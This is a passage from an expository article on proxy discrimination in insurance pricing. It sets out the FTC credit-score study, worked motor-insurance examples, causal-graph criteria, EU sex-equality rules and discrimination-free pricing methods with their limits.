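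With the adjusted score effects, the increase in predicted claims fell from 10% to 8.9% for African Americans and from 4.2% to 3.5% for Hispanics. The proxy effect accounted for about a ninth of the first increase and a sixth of the second. Some ordinary rating factors, such as how long a customer had been with the insurer, had proportionally similar proxy effects. But neighbourhood income is a crude measure of a person's own income, so the scores may still have acted partly as a proxy for individual poverty.

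The FTC also compared claims with the premiums customers paid. Across the four coverages, insurers paid out 62% of premiums in claims for non-Hispanic whites, 67% for Asians, 80% for African Americans and 81% for Hispanics. On the actuarial view, this suggests that African American and Hispanic customers were paying too little relative to their expected claims, whatever their average premiums were. The Illinois quotes that Huang and Hooker analysed suggest the opposite, since minority zip codes had higher prices at comparable risk. Huang and Hooker also found proxy effects above their threshold at 16 of the 34 insurers, but they tested whole tariffs, not credit scores.

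The study did not settle the dispute. The FTC reported that its commissioners voted 4–1 to publish it. An insurers' trade association said the study removed any doubt about the value of credit information (Insurance Journal, *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says*, 2007). Critics called it "biased insurance industry propaganda" (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring*, 2007). They had some reason to worry about the data, since the five insurers had already supplied the same information for a study that industry associations commissioned. But a biased sample would not explain why several earlier studies, including one by the Texas insurance department, also found that scores predict claims.

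### Variables that predict only by revealing the group

ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers Dispute FTC Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007) reports that consumer groups also objected to the standard of proof. They argued that if insurers need not explain a correlation, they could price on any characteristic, such as hair colour. A defender of the actuarial view can accept this, since hair colour would be useful if it did predict claims. A variable that predicts claims only because it reveals a protected attribute is a harder case for this view.

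Suppose men cost a motor insurer €400 a year and women €300, and nothing else affects claims. The law prohibits pricing by sex. The insurer has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women subscribe to a certain magazine. Subscribers then cost €380 on average and everyone else €320. With enough customers the difference is credible, it will last as long as the readership does, and no permitted factor already in the tariff accounts for it. The magazine therefore meets the 2005 standard, and a €60 surcharge for subscribers reflects a real difference in average cost, even though women who subscribe cost no more than other women.

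The draft's "rational explanation" criterion might not exclude the magazine either. The insurer could explain that most subscribers are men and that men make more claims, an explanation that is neither obscure nor arbitrary. The draft would also require actuaries to follow the law on protected classes and to consider unintended bias, but it does not specify how much bias is too much.

Race itself can pass a test based only on prediction. Barry and Charpentier recount that in 1884 Massachusetts prohibited life insurers from charging Black and white customers different rates. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, with support from the insurer Prudential, published a book on the higher mortality of Black Americans. He argued that equal rates would be statistically inequitable and that insurers could therefore comply only by refusing to insure Black customers. Modern actuaries accept that the law may prohibit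 using race. But the reason for that prohibition comes from outside the actuarial view, which provides no grounds for rejecting another variable that reintroduces the same price difference.

Based on the FTC's first test, a regulator could amend the standard to require that a variable predict claims among people who share the protected attribute. This would exclude the magazine but permit credit scores. It would also permit engine size in the earlier example, because engine size predicts claims within each sex, even though part of the unaware price's surcharge for large engines reflects sex. The amendment would therefore exclude variables that act only as proxies, but it would not remove the proxy effects of variables that also predict claims in their own right.

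### The cost of excluding correlated variables

Defenders reply that most useful rating factors correlate with some protected group. If regulators excluded every factor with a proxy effect, they would have to remove credit scores and also the length of time a customer has been with the insurer. Each removal would also shift costs to people with lower expected claims.

The FTC's figures give an idea of who would pay more under a ban on scores. Using scores lowered predicted claims for 59% of customers, with a median reduction of 13%, and raised them for 41%, with a median increase of 16%. Removing scores would reverse those changes. Some people in the groups that a ban is meant to protect would then pay more, since scores raised predicted claims for 64% of African Americans but not for the other 36%. The agency also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims effectively while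 narrowing the differences between groups.

These figures are a good reason not to remove a variable merely because it correlates with race, but they do not justify keeping a variable like the magazine subscription. If the insurer stopped using it, everyone would pay €350, and the 80% of women who do not subscribe would pay €30 more than they do now, although their expected claims are only €300. This would raise prices for low-risk people, but so does the ban on pricing by sex, and lawmakers accepted that effect when they passed it.

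An insurer can also keep a variable instead of removing it, and reduce its weight to what it predicts once the model accounts for the protected attribute. The FTC's estimates imply that this would make little difference for credit scores, because using them would still raise African Americans' predicted claims by 8.9%, compared with 10% without the adjustment. On the actuarial view, the remaining increase is fair because it reflects differences in claims that scores predict among people of the same race.

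## The view that a permitted variable must cause the risk

Under the causal view, a variable is legitimate if changing it would change a person's expected claims. Regulators should therefore permit mileage, because every extra mile is another chance of an accident. They should exclude a magazine subscription if subscribers cost more to insure only because most of them are men, since a man who cancels his subscription is no less likely to crash. A test based only on prediction would let insurers price on the subscription.

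The distinction is old in insurance. Barry and Charpentier cite a 1977 article by Works, who contrasted the "true variables" of risk with the cheap indicators that underwriters used in place of solid information about a customer. The plaintiffs in the US class actions of the 1980s applied the same reasoning to sex when they argued that women had lower motor claims because they drove fewer miles.

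### Mileage in place of sex

In the earlier example with 1,000 drivers, men cost €100 more than women with the same engine size. Suppose mileage accounts for all of that difference. Women drive 5,000 miles a year on average and men 10,000, whatever their engine size. Expected claims are €200, plus €200 for a large engine, plus 2 cents a mile. The table compares three tariffs.

| Rating factors | Women's average | Men's average | Woman, small engine, 15,000 miles | Man, small engine, 5,000 miles |
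|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine size | €372 | €528 | €320 | €320 |
| Engine size and sex | €340 | €560 | €300 | €400 |
| Engine size and mileage | €340 | €560 | €500 | €300 |

Replacing sex with mileage leaves both group averages unchanged, but a woman who drives a lot and a man who drives little now each pay a premium that matches their own expected claims. Adding mileage to a tariff based on engine size alone widens the gap between men's and women's average premiums from €156 to €220. On the causal view, this wider gap is fair because it comes entirely from differences in engine size and mileage.

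Telematics devices record how far and how someone drives, so their data can help test the plaintiffs' argument. If distance and driving style account for the difference in claims between men and women, sex should stop predicting claims once a model includes those variables. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, cite Boucher and Pigeon (2024) for the finding that behavioural data dilute the predictive power of protected attributes. This partly supports the plaintiffs' argument, since a diluted effect may not be zero. Côté and colleagues add that behavioural data may still encode disparities between groups, as mileage does in the example.

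### How causal graphs work

A causal graph is a diagram of assumptions about which variables influence which. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows may not form a loop. The graph for the motor example has two branches:

sex → engine size → claims

sex → mileage → claims

Each variable has an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and an independent random term. The equation for claims is

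claims = 200 + 200 × (1 if the engine is large, otherwise 0) + 0.02 × miles + chance

Sex does not appear in this equation, and the graph has no direct arrow from sex to claims. Under the graph's assumptions, sex therefore affects claims only through engine size and mileage.

A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and it represents causal influence. Two variables can also be correlated because they share a cause. Engine size and claims are linked in this way, by a path that starts against the direction of an arrow:

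engine size ← sex → mileage → claims

Drivers with large engines cost more partly because most of them are men, who drive further. This accounts for the extra €60 in the engine surcharge. Statisticians call this kind of link a backdoor path and call sex a confounder.

To isolate the effect of engine size, imagine that a researcher assigned engines at random. The arrow from sex to engine size would disappear, and both engine classes would average 7,500 miles. The notation "do" marks a value that someone has set in this way:

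E[claims | large] − E[claims | small] = 580 − 320 = €260

E[claims | do(large)] − E[claims | do(small)] = 550 − 350 = €200

Insurers cannot assign engines to drivers, but they can get the same €200 by comparing drivers of the same sex or with the same mileage, since either comparison closes the backdoor path. An insurer with accurate mileage data therefore doesn't need to know drivers' sex. If drivers misreport their mileage, some of the proxy effect will return.

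Some variables predict claims within every group without causing them. In an example from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they do not drive more aggressively, so a surcharge on red cars overcharges them. Colour does not cause accidents, but it does contain some information about aggressiveness. In a linear model, an insurer can use that information by including race as well as colour, so that the model compares drivers of the same race. If the insurer leaves race out, it cannot separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

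### Resolving variables and proxies

Computer scientists have used causal graphs to define discrimination in automated decisions generally. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, the resolving variable is the applicant's choice of department. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

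In the motor example, sex affects the price through engine size and mileage. If the regulator treats both variables as resolving, the tariff has no unresolved discrimination. If the regulator treats only mileage as resolving, the effect through engine size is unresolved discrimination.

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute influences and that we think should not affect the decision. In what they call the sceptical viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the price is a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. In the benevolent viewpoint, a path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A regulator who took the sceptical viewpoint would ask the insurer to justify each variable, while one who took the benevolent viewpoint would have to identify the objectionable variables itself.

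Resolving variables resemble the permitted variables in conditional demographic parity, but the causal criterion applies only to directed paths. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes an insurer that prices on driving records, where religion correlates with the record but does not influence it. Average prices then differ between religions, so the tariff fails demographic parity. But it has no unresolved discrimination, even if the driving record is not labelled as resolving.

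This focus on directed paths can also miss proxies. Chockler and Halpern (2021) object that a protected attribute does not always influence its proxies. A surname, for instance, may reveal someone's ethnicity because both come from the person's parents, not because one causes the other.

Deleting a proxy is not always enough either. Suppose a regulator considers neighbourhood a proxy for race, and living in a certain neighbourhood adds 2,000 miles to a person's annual driving because jobs are far away. At 2 cents a mile, residents pay €40 more even if the tariff ignores neighbourhood. Kilbertus and colleagues require that setting the proxy to a different value leave the distribution of decisions unchanged:

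P(price | do(proxy = p)) = P(price | do(proxy = p′))

In a linear model, if the proxy raises another variable by β and the price rises by λ per unit of that variable, the insurer must subtract λβ from the price. Here that means a €40 discount for residents, who would then pay less than their expected claims. This conflicts with the idea that people should pay for whatever causes their risk, because the extra miles cause extra claims.

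### How actuaries apply the graphs

In *A fair price to pay*, Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025) introduced a causal graph designed for insurance and used it to define direct and indirect discrimination. Under the rule for causal pricing in their 2026 paper, the model should include only allowed factors with a causal link to claims, and each must change the premium by as much as it changes the risk. A factor can qualify even if customers can't control it, so age qualifies if good evidence supports its causal link to claims.

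Côté and colleagues prefer the term "proxy effect" to "proxy", because even a genuine risk factor can have a proxy effect. Under their rule, the insurer can keep engine size as a pricing variable but can charge only the €200 that reflects its causal effect on risk.

A variable may also be useful for estimating prices even if prices should not depend on it. In an illustrative graph by Côté and colleagues, the vehicle model affects claims directly, while credit history correlates with claims only because income influences both. To estimate the effect of the vehicle, the insurer must control for income or credit history. Under their rule, the insurer could use credit data for this estimate but could not charge people more for poor credit.

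Hardy, Araiza Iturria and Marriott (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, use graphs to separate risk factors, which cause claims, from other rating factors. The graphs also help them decide when to correct a price. If the protected attribute is a confounder, they generally prefer a discrimination-free price to the unaware price. If the attribute has no direct effect on claims, they generally prefer the unaware price, because the two prices should in principle be the same and measurement error can create spurious differences between them. Araiza Iturria, in *Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, makes the choice depend on the social context as well as the risk factors.

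Hardy and colleagues describe a case in which a low credit score indicates a willingness to take risks in one racial group but is unrelated to risk in another. If the correct surcharges were €100 and zero, a discrimination-free price with equal weights would charge both groups €50, which is too little for the first group and too much for the second.

They also tested pricing models on a simulated population of Wisconsin drivers, for whom they knew the true expected claims. Black policyholders made slightly more claims than white ones (0.200 per policyholder against 0.187), but their claims cost less on average ($5,282 against $6,536). On these figures, an insurer that predicted the number of claims correctly but applied the overall average cost of $6,388 to everyone would charge Black policyholders about 21% more than their expected claims, and white policyholders about 2% less.

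A model of claim costs that used all the rating factors passed all four of the researchers' tests for racial discrimination. It failed one when they replaced zip code with the area's average income. Leaving out a relevant variable, or using a rough substitute, can therefore hurt a minority. Real insurers cannot check this as easily because they do not know the true expected claims.

### Sex in European law

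Directive 2004/113/EC requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. Under Article 5(1), the use of sex as an actuarial factor in new insurance contracts must not lead to differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. Article 5(2) let member states keep proportionate differences if sex was a determining factor in assessing the risk and accurate data supported this. Insurers could meet that condition with statistics, without showing that sex caused the claims.

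The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of this exemption for life insurance. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice held that an exemption with no time limit conflicted with the Directive's aim of equal treatment and with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court did not decide whether sex causes differences in risk.

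The Advocate General, who advised the Court, had compared sex to race as a characteristic that people cannot influence. Barry and Charpentier link this argument to the philosophical distinction between risks that people choose and risks that result from bad luck. The argument would apply even if sex did cause claims, so the ban on using sex itself to set prices does not follow from the causal view.

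The causal view fits better with the rules on other variables. The Commission's guidelines, adopted in December 2011, permit correlated factors such as engine size if they are "true risk factors in their own right".

The phrase sounds like a causal test, but an insurer could apply it as a statistical one by adding sex to the model and checking whether the other factor still predicts claims. Engine size passes both tests in the motor example. The tests would disagree about red paint if men, rather than a racial group, preferred red cars. Colour would pass the statistical test, because aggressive drivers of either sex prefer red, but it would fail the causal test because it does not cause claims.

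Actuaries also disagree about how much indirect discrimination the law permits. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, conclude that insurers may use a true risk factor that correlates with sex even if indirect discrimination results. For companies that want to comply with the spirit of the law as well as its letter, they propose also checking that, among customers who pay the same premium, average claims equal that premium at every level of the sensitive factor, such as engine size. The tariff based only on engine size passes this check despite its €60 proxy effect, because drivers with large engines pay €580 and cost €580 on average.

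Other actuaries argue that strict compliance with the Directive requires demographic parity, although they accept that the Commission's guidelines permit more. An insurer could satisfy this reading by forming only risk classes that contain the same share of women as its whole portfolio. In the motor example, the insurer could not use engine size to separate customers, since 80% of small-engine drivers are women and 80% of large-engine drivers are men. An insurer with no other data would have to charge everyone €450. Under the guidelines' more permissive reading, it could keep pricing on engine size.

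US insurers have opposed a causal standard. *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, written for NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, criticizes a draft paper in which state regulators asked insurers to explain how their variables relate to risk. The NAMIC paper argues that courts judge a rating factor by its predictive accuracy and that state law does not require causation.

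### Disagreements about the graph

A regulator that adopts the causal view needs a causal graph, and insurance data alone may not identify the right one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the observed data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. This holds even if someone has already chosen the resolving variables, because different graphs can produce the same data. Extra assumptions sometimes settle the question, but they need to be justified. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the criteria for resolving variables and proxies depend on a valid graph.

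Red cars might have more accidents because aggressive drivers buy them, or because other drivers misjudge their speed. If nobody measures aggressiveness, claims records could look the same in both cases. Repainting cars at random would distinguish the two explanations, but nobody can randomly assign race or sex.

Disputes over whether a variable causes a risk can last for decades. Barry and Charpentier recount that in 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Partly because of this controversy, life insurers did not use smoking status in their mortality tables until the 1980s. A strict causal standard can therefore delay the use of a real risk factor. It can also admit a false one if the people who apply the standard share a prejudice. In the 1890s Frederick Hoffman attributed the higher mortality of Black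 Americans to an innate racial cause, while others would have looked for environmental and social causes.

Lindholm and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Insurers rarely observe every risk factor or fully understand how the factors influence each other. If insurers could use only direct causes of claims, they would probably have fewer variables and less accurate prices.

Côté and colleagues reply that actuaries already make many causal assumptions when they choose rating factors, and that a graph makes these assumptions explicit. Critics can then challenge a particular arrow in the graph. Hardy and colleagues, who also favour graphs, concede that the graphs are subjective and ask whether the judgement involved in drawing them might introduce more bias.

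Researchers can test some causal claims by checking their consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, compared new and old cars to test one explanation for why credit scores predict claims. In the motor example, if sex still predicted claims after a model included accurate data on distance and driving style, the graph would be missing an arrow. A regulator could therefore ask insurers for a plausible mechanism and the results of such checks, without demanding proof. The magazine would not meet this standard because it has no mechanism of its own.

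### Causes that result from past discrimination

Even a correct causal graph can justify price differences that many people would consider unjust. Barry and Charpentier report that redlining led to worse services and infrastructure in some American cities. If bad roads in redlined areas now cause more accidents, location does cause claims, and residents pay more because of the earlier discrimination.

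Côté and colleagues note that uneven enforcement of traffic laws may distort driving records and inflate premiums for vulnerable groups. Unlike charging for bad roads, pricing on these records is then open to objection on the causal view, because a driver whom the police stop more often is not necessarily more dangerous.

Removing proxy effects may also leave most of a price gap in place. Côté and colleagues studied at-fault damage claims for about 768,000 vehicles in Québec, treating credit score as the protected attribute. Claims averaged about $190 a year. With unaware prices, the distance between the premium distributions of drivers with low and high scores was about $63. Prices designed to remove the proxy effects of the other variables reduced it to about $50. If their assumptions hold, roughly four fifths of the difference came from variables that predict claims among drivers with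 similar credit.

Defenders of the causal view can answer that the claims are real whatever their history, and that a city should repair bad roads rather than change insurance prices. Alternatively, a regulator could follow Kilbertus and colleagues and decline to treat location as a resolving variable. The path from race through location to the price would then count as unresolved discrimination, even though location does affect claims. But the graph would be the same whichever label the regulator chose, so the regulator would need another reason for its choice, such as a judgement about who should bear the costs of redlining.

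## The view that a variable may stay once its link to the protected attribute is removed

On the adjustment view, a regulator can let an insurer charge more for a large engine, but only by the amount that a large engine adds to expected claims among drivers of the same sex. The causal view gives the same €200 surcharge, but it requires an assumed graph of what causes what. The adjustment view requires only data on claims, rating factors and the protected attribute, so an insurer can apply it to credit scores even though nobody has established why they predict accidents.

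### Estimating with the attribute, pricing without it

The method comes from economics. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, considered models that assign prices or eligibility where the law prohibits factors such as race, sex and age. Variables that correlate with the prohibited ones, such as zip codes and credit scores, are then contentious. Instead of banning them, Pope and Sydnor proposed a calculation with two steps:

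1. Fit the model to past outcomes with the protected attribute included, so that the other variables do not absorb its effect.
2. Use that model to set prices, but average out the protected attribute so that a person's own group makes no difference.

Suppose expected claims are the same as in the earlier motor example, but the mix of customers is different. Expected claims are €300 for a woman with a small engine, €200 more for a large engine and €100 more for a man. Men make up 80% of the insurer's 400 drivers with large engines, 30% of its 600 drivers with small engines, and half of all 1,000 drivers.

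A regression that includes sex recovers the true amounts:

claims = 300 + 200 × (1 if the engine is large, otherwise 0) + 100 × (1 if the driver is a man, otherwise 0)

The insurer then replaces the last term with 100 × 0.5 for everyone and charges €350 for a small engine and €550 for a large one. If it instead leaves sex out of the regression, the prices are €330 and €580, because the coefficient on engine size rises from 200 to 250. The table compares these tariffs with the tariff under a ban on engine size. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between the price and the driver's expected claims given both engine size and sex.

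| Tariff | Small engine | Large engine | Women's average | Men's average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex left out | €330 | €580 | €370 | €490 | €44 |
| Sex averaged out | €350 | €550 | €382 | €478 | €50 |
| Engine size banned too | €430 | €430 | €430 | €430 | €130 |

Averaging out sex narrows the gap between men's and women's average premiums from €120 to €96 and makes prices slightly less accurate. Banning engine size closes the gap but nearly triples the error. Pope and Sydnor make the same comparison and say their method can eliminate proxy effects without the accuracy lost by restricting contentious variables outright. Their data came from a US system that predicts which unemployed workers are likely to use up their benefits, not from insurance claims.

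The method also removes the effect of the magazine subscription, which predicted claims only because most subscribers were men. Once the regression includes sex, the coefficient on the subscription falls to zero and every driver pays €350. The regulator does not have to identify the subscription as a proxy beforehand.

### The coefficient shift as a test

The fall in the engine coefficient from 250 to 200 can itself serve as a test for proxy effects. Huang and Hooker take the idea from Pope and Sydnor and compare two regressions:

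price = μ + φ × W + γ × (permitted variables)

price = μ′ + φ′ × W + κ × A + γ′ × (permitted variables)

W is the suspected proxy and A is the protected attribute. The shift, φ − φ′, is the part of W's coefficient that disappears when A enters the regression. Huang and Hooker flag a variable if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original coefficient. Testing for significance requires the right standard error, and they describe the 10% threshold as a researcher's judgement. Engine size would exceed the threshold, since its shift of 50 is 20% of its original coefficient of 250.

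That 20% comes from regressions on claims, but Huang and Hooker use prices, and with prices the test would find nothing in this example. The tariff that leaves out sex depends on engine size alone, so adding sex to the regression would leave the engine coefficient at 250 and give sex a coefficient of zero. A regression on prices shows a shift only if it fails to reproduce the tariff, for example because the auditor has omitted rating factors that correlate with the protected attribute. To find a proxy effect like the one in the engine surcharge, a regulator needs data on claims as well as prices.

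### The discrimination-free price

In 2022 Lindholm and his co-authors gave a formula that works for any pricing model, including a neural network with no coefficients to compare. It differs from the unaware price only in its weights:

unaware price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

discrimination-free price = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The sums run over the groups d. The unaware price weights each group by its share of the people with rating factors x, whereas the weights P*(d) are the same for everyone. For large engines, equal weights give 500 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.5 = €550 instead of the unaware price of €580.

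Insurers would normally use each group's share of the portfolio as its weight, but the formula allows other weights. In the engine example, the choice of weights affects only the general level of prices. With all the weight on men, the prices would be €400 and €600, still €200 apart. If engine size affects the sexes differently, the weights also change the difference between the prices. For example, if a large engine adds €100 for women and €300 for men, equal weights give a surcharge of €200, and putting all the weight on women gives €100. The aim of removing the proxy effect is no reason to prefer either surcharge.

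The premium total may also need correcting. With those last figures, claims average €454 per driver, but the discrimination-free price with equal weights averages only €430, because most large engines belong to men, whose claims rise most with engine size. To cover claims, the insurer would have to raise every premium by about 6%, the kind of proportional scaling that Côté and colleagues recommend.

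Removing a proxy effect does not always help the group that objectors want to protect. In the table, the 420 women with small engines pay €20 more after the adjustment, and the 80 women with large engines pay €30 less. On average, women pay €12 more and men pay €12 less. If one group costs more than the other by the same amount at every value of the rating factors, the adjustment always shifts money towards the group with higher expected claims. That group is men in this example, but it would have been African American and Hispanic customers in the Federal Trade Commission's data on credit scores.

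An insurer that makes the adjustment alone also risks losing small-engine drivers to a rival that keeps the unaware price and can offer them €330 instead of €350. The method therefore probably depends on a rule that binds all insurers.

### What conditional demographic parity cannot detect

If engine size is a permitted variable, both the unaware and the discrimination-free tariff satisfy conditional demographic parity, because women and men with the same engine size pay the same. If no variables are permitted, both tariffs fail, with gaps of €120 and €96. In each case the two tariffs get the same result, even though only the unaware tariff contains a proxy effect.

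Conditional demographic parity compares people with the same engine size, but the proxy effect lies in the price difference between engine sizes. The criterion therefore cannot detect proxying within a permitted variable, however good the data. A regulator who wants to permit engine size but not the extra €50 needs a second test, which requires claims data for each protected group.

Boonen and colleagues require that a permitted variable not act as a proxy for the protected attribute. On the adjustment view, whether engine size meets this condition depends on the tariff. It fails if the surcharge is €250 but passes if the surcharge is €200.

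### Why group parity is a different requirement

Equalizing prices between groups, as demographic parity requires, does not always remove proxy discrimination, although some insurers and researchers hope it will. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, build on a 2024 proof of this result. A price that avoids proxy discrimination can also fail demographic parity.

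The first half of the proof also covers two other criteria from machine learning. Equalized odds requires prices to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same claims. Predictive parity requires claims to be independent of the attribute among people who pay the same price. The discrimination-free engine tariff fails predictive parity, because among drivers who pay €550, men's claims average €600 and women's €500. In 2022 Lindholm and colleagues had already found that their example price, which contained no proxy effect but failed demographic parity, also failed the other two criteria. They called the result puzzling and invited feedback.

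Extending the magazine example illustrates the other half. Men cost the insurer €400 and women €300, there are equal numbers of each, and subscribers pay €60 more than other drivers. Suppose the insurer also gives a €60 discount to members of a certain club. 80% of men and 20% of women belong to the club, the same shares as subscribe to the magazine, and membership is unrelated to subscription within each sex. If the insurer sets its base price so that total premiums cover claims, the prices are as follows.

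| Driver | Price | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber, not a club member | €410 | 16% | 16% |
| Both or neither | €350 | 68% | 68% |
| Club member, not a subscriber | €290 | 16% | 16% |

Men and women have the same distribution of prices, so the tariff satisfies even the strict form of demographic parity. But a woman who subscribes to the magazine and does not belong to the club pays €410, although she costs the insurer no more than any other woman. She still pays the surcharge because most subscribers are men, and the discount offsets it only in the group averages.

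Removing a proxy effect can even widen the gap between groups. If ownership is reversed, so that men make up 30% of large-engine drivers and 80% of small-engine drivers, and the original costs still apply, the unaware prices are €380 for small engines and €530 for large ones. Women then pay €75 more than men on average, because most women have large engines. The discrimination-free prices are €360 and €560, and women pay €100 more. The gap is smaller in the unaware tariff because men's higher costs raise the price of small engines.

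### Measuring proxy discrimination in a finished tariff

An auditor may need to quantify the proxy discrimination in a tariff without knowing how the insurer built it. The 2026 measure compares the tariff with the nearest tariff that has no proxy discrimination.

1. The auditor estimates expected claims with the protected attribute included, and calculates for every policyholder what the model would predict if he or she belonged to each group.
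2. The auditor forms a weighted average of those predictions plus a constant. The weights must be the same for everyone, cannot be negative and can add up to at most one. If they add up to less than one, prices respond less to risk and the constant makes up the difference.
3. Among all such combinations, the auditor finds the one closest to the actual prices and divides the mean squared distance by the variance of those prices.

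With c for the constant and v for the weights, the measure is

PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ v(d) × μ(X, d))²] / Var(π(X))

A score of zero means the tariff is free of proxy discrimination under this definition, and the maximum score is one. In the engine example with prices of €330 and €580, no allowed combination can produce a price difference of more than €200 between engine sizes. That leaves €50 of the €250 difference unexplained, so the score is (50/250)² = 0.04. The 20% coefficient shift on claims measures the same effect, but the score looks much smaller because it is a squared ratio.

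Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to a large multinational insurer's motor portfolio from around the turn of the century, with 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor how many people in each group it covered, but did not use it in pricing. The researchers replaced the names of the five groups with random codes. Group 1 made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the others made between 23 and 26.

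They used a neural network to calculate three prices. The table also gives their measure of demographic unfairness, the share of the variance in prices that comes from differences between the groups' average prices.

| Price | Demographic unfairness | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity used as a rating factor | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Unaware | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

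Moving from the unaware to the discrimination-free price removed only about a sixth of the demographic unfairness. Most of the difference between groups therefore came from rating factors that predict claims within each group. The proxy discrimination score was 0.00277, and its square root is about 0.05, so the typical proxy effect was about 5% as large as the typical variation in prices.

The effect was strongest for group 1, with a sharp peak among drivers aged about 20. Lindholm and colleagues measured each rating factor's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among interacting contributors. The largest contribution came from a factor they call covariate 17, whose real name they withhold for commercial reasons. One of its five levels contained 17% of group 1 but less than 2% of every other group, and some customers at that level had predicted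 claims up to 0.06 a year above the benchmark, in a portfolio that averaged about 0.25 claims a year. Two other factors had negative contributions, which suggests that they reduced the proxy effect, so deleting every factor that correlates with ethnicity could have made it worse.

The definition is debatable because a tariff distorted by a proxy effect can still score zero, provided the distortion makes prices respond less to risk. The reversed engine example, with prices of €380 and €530, scores zero because the difference of €150 is three quarters of the correct €200, which the measure counts as a deliberate flattening of prices. Lindholm and colleagues note that for unaware prices one could require the constant to be zero and the weights to add up to one, in which case the same tariff would score about 0.11.

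The measure also counts price differences that have nothing to do with the protected attribute. For example, an insurer's score would rise if it charged more for some star signs, even if star signs predicted neither claims nor ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues accept this because they consider price differences unrelated to claims undesirable anyway. But a regulator cannot conclude from a high score alone that the insurer is inferring ethnicity.

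### Putting the effect in dollars

A single score for a portfolio does not tell an actuary which customers pay too much. The toolbox by Côté and colleagues therefore calculates the difference between the unaware price and the discrimination-free price, which they call the aware premium, for each policyholder. They call this difference proxy vulnerability. With two groups, 0 and 1, it equals

[μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)] × [P(1 | x) − P(1)]

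The first bracket is the difference in expected claims between the groups for people with the same rating factors. The second is how much the rating factors reveal about whether someone is in group 1. If either is zero, there is no proxy effect. In the first engine example, drivers with large engines pay 100 × (0.8 − 0.5) = €30 too much, and those with small engines pay 100 × (0.5 − 0.3) = €20 too little.

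In the Québec motor data, where the protected attribute was a low credit score, the effect was very uneven. If a regulator only required insurers to leave out the credit score, most policyholders would get a modest rebate, but a minority would pay 15–30% too much. Côté and colleagues mapped the results and found that some of the most affected customers lived in Montréal-Nord, a borough where immigrants make up 42% of the population. Proxy effects for credit may therefore also heavily affect groups that the data do not record.

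The toolbox includes three other benchmarks. The best-estimate premium uses the protected attribute directly. The corrective premium also uses it, but to adjust prices until both groups have the same distribution. The hyperaware premium comes as close as possible to the corrective premium without using the attribute directly. In Québec, the distance between the two groups' premium distributions was $117 for the best-estimate premium, about $50 for both the aware and hyperaware premiums, and less than $1 for the corrective premium. In these data, an insurer that could not use the credit score when quoting would therefore have come almost no closer to parity by choosing the hyperaware premium over the aware one.

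### The data it requires

An insurer can quote a discrimination-free price without knowing the customer's group, but it must know the group of enough past customers to estimate μ(x, d). This requirement conflicts with the common practice of not collecting protected attributes. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), writing about anti-discrimination law and artificial intelligence, list two possible reforms that together match this approach. Lawmakers could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected-class membership, and could require statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables.

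Several methods reduce the amount of sensitive data an insurer needs. Lindholm and his co-authors showed that a neural network can learn to predict both claims and group membership when the insurer has the attribute for only some policies. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with attributes that the insurer receives only in privacy-protected form.

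In a simple version of such protection, a computer reverses each driver's recorded sex with a probability of 25% before the insurer sees it. Among large-engine drivers, 80% of whom are men, the records would show 65% men. An insurer that knows the error rate can calculate the true share, (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.8, without knowing any individual's sex. It can correct average claims in a similar way, but it needs more data because of the added noise.

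Discrimination-insensitive pricing, a related proposal, reweights the insurer's data as little as possible so that a small change in the protected attribute no longer affects the price.

### Limits of the adjustment

The calculation depends on accurate estimates of what each group would cost at each value of the rating factors. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho examined using consumer data to target food-safety inspections, which could disproportionately harm Asian establishments. They tested Pope and Sydnor's solution and found it may have limitations.

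The discrimination-free price is hard to estimate where the groups hardly overlap. If every policyholder in a postcode belongs to the same ethnic group, there are no data on what members of other groups would cost there. The model must extrapolate from other areas, and flexible models can extrapolate badly. Conditional demographic parity has a similar problem, because an auditor has no groups to compare within that postcode. But the discrimination-free method still produces a price, so customers pay an amount that depends on the extrapolation.

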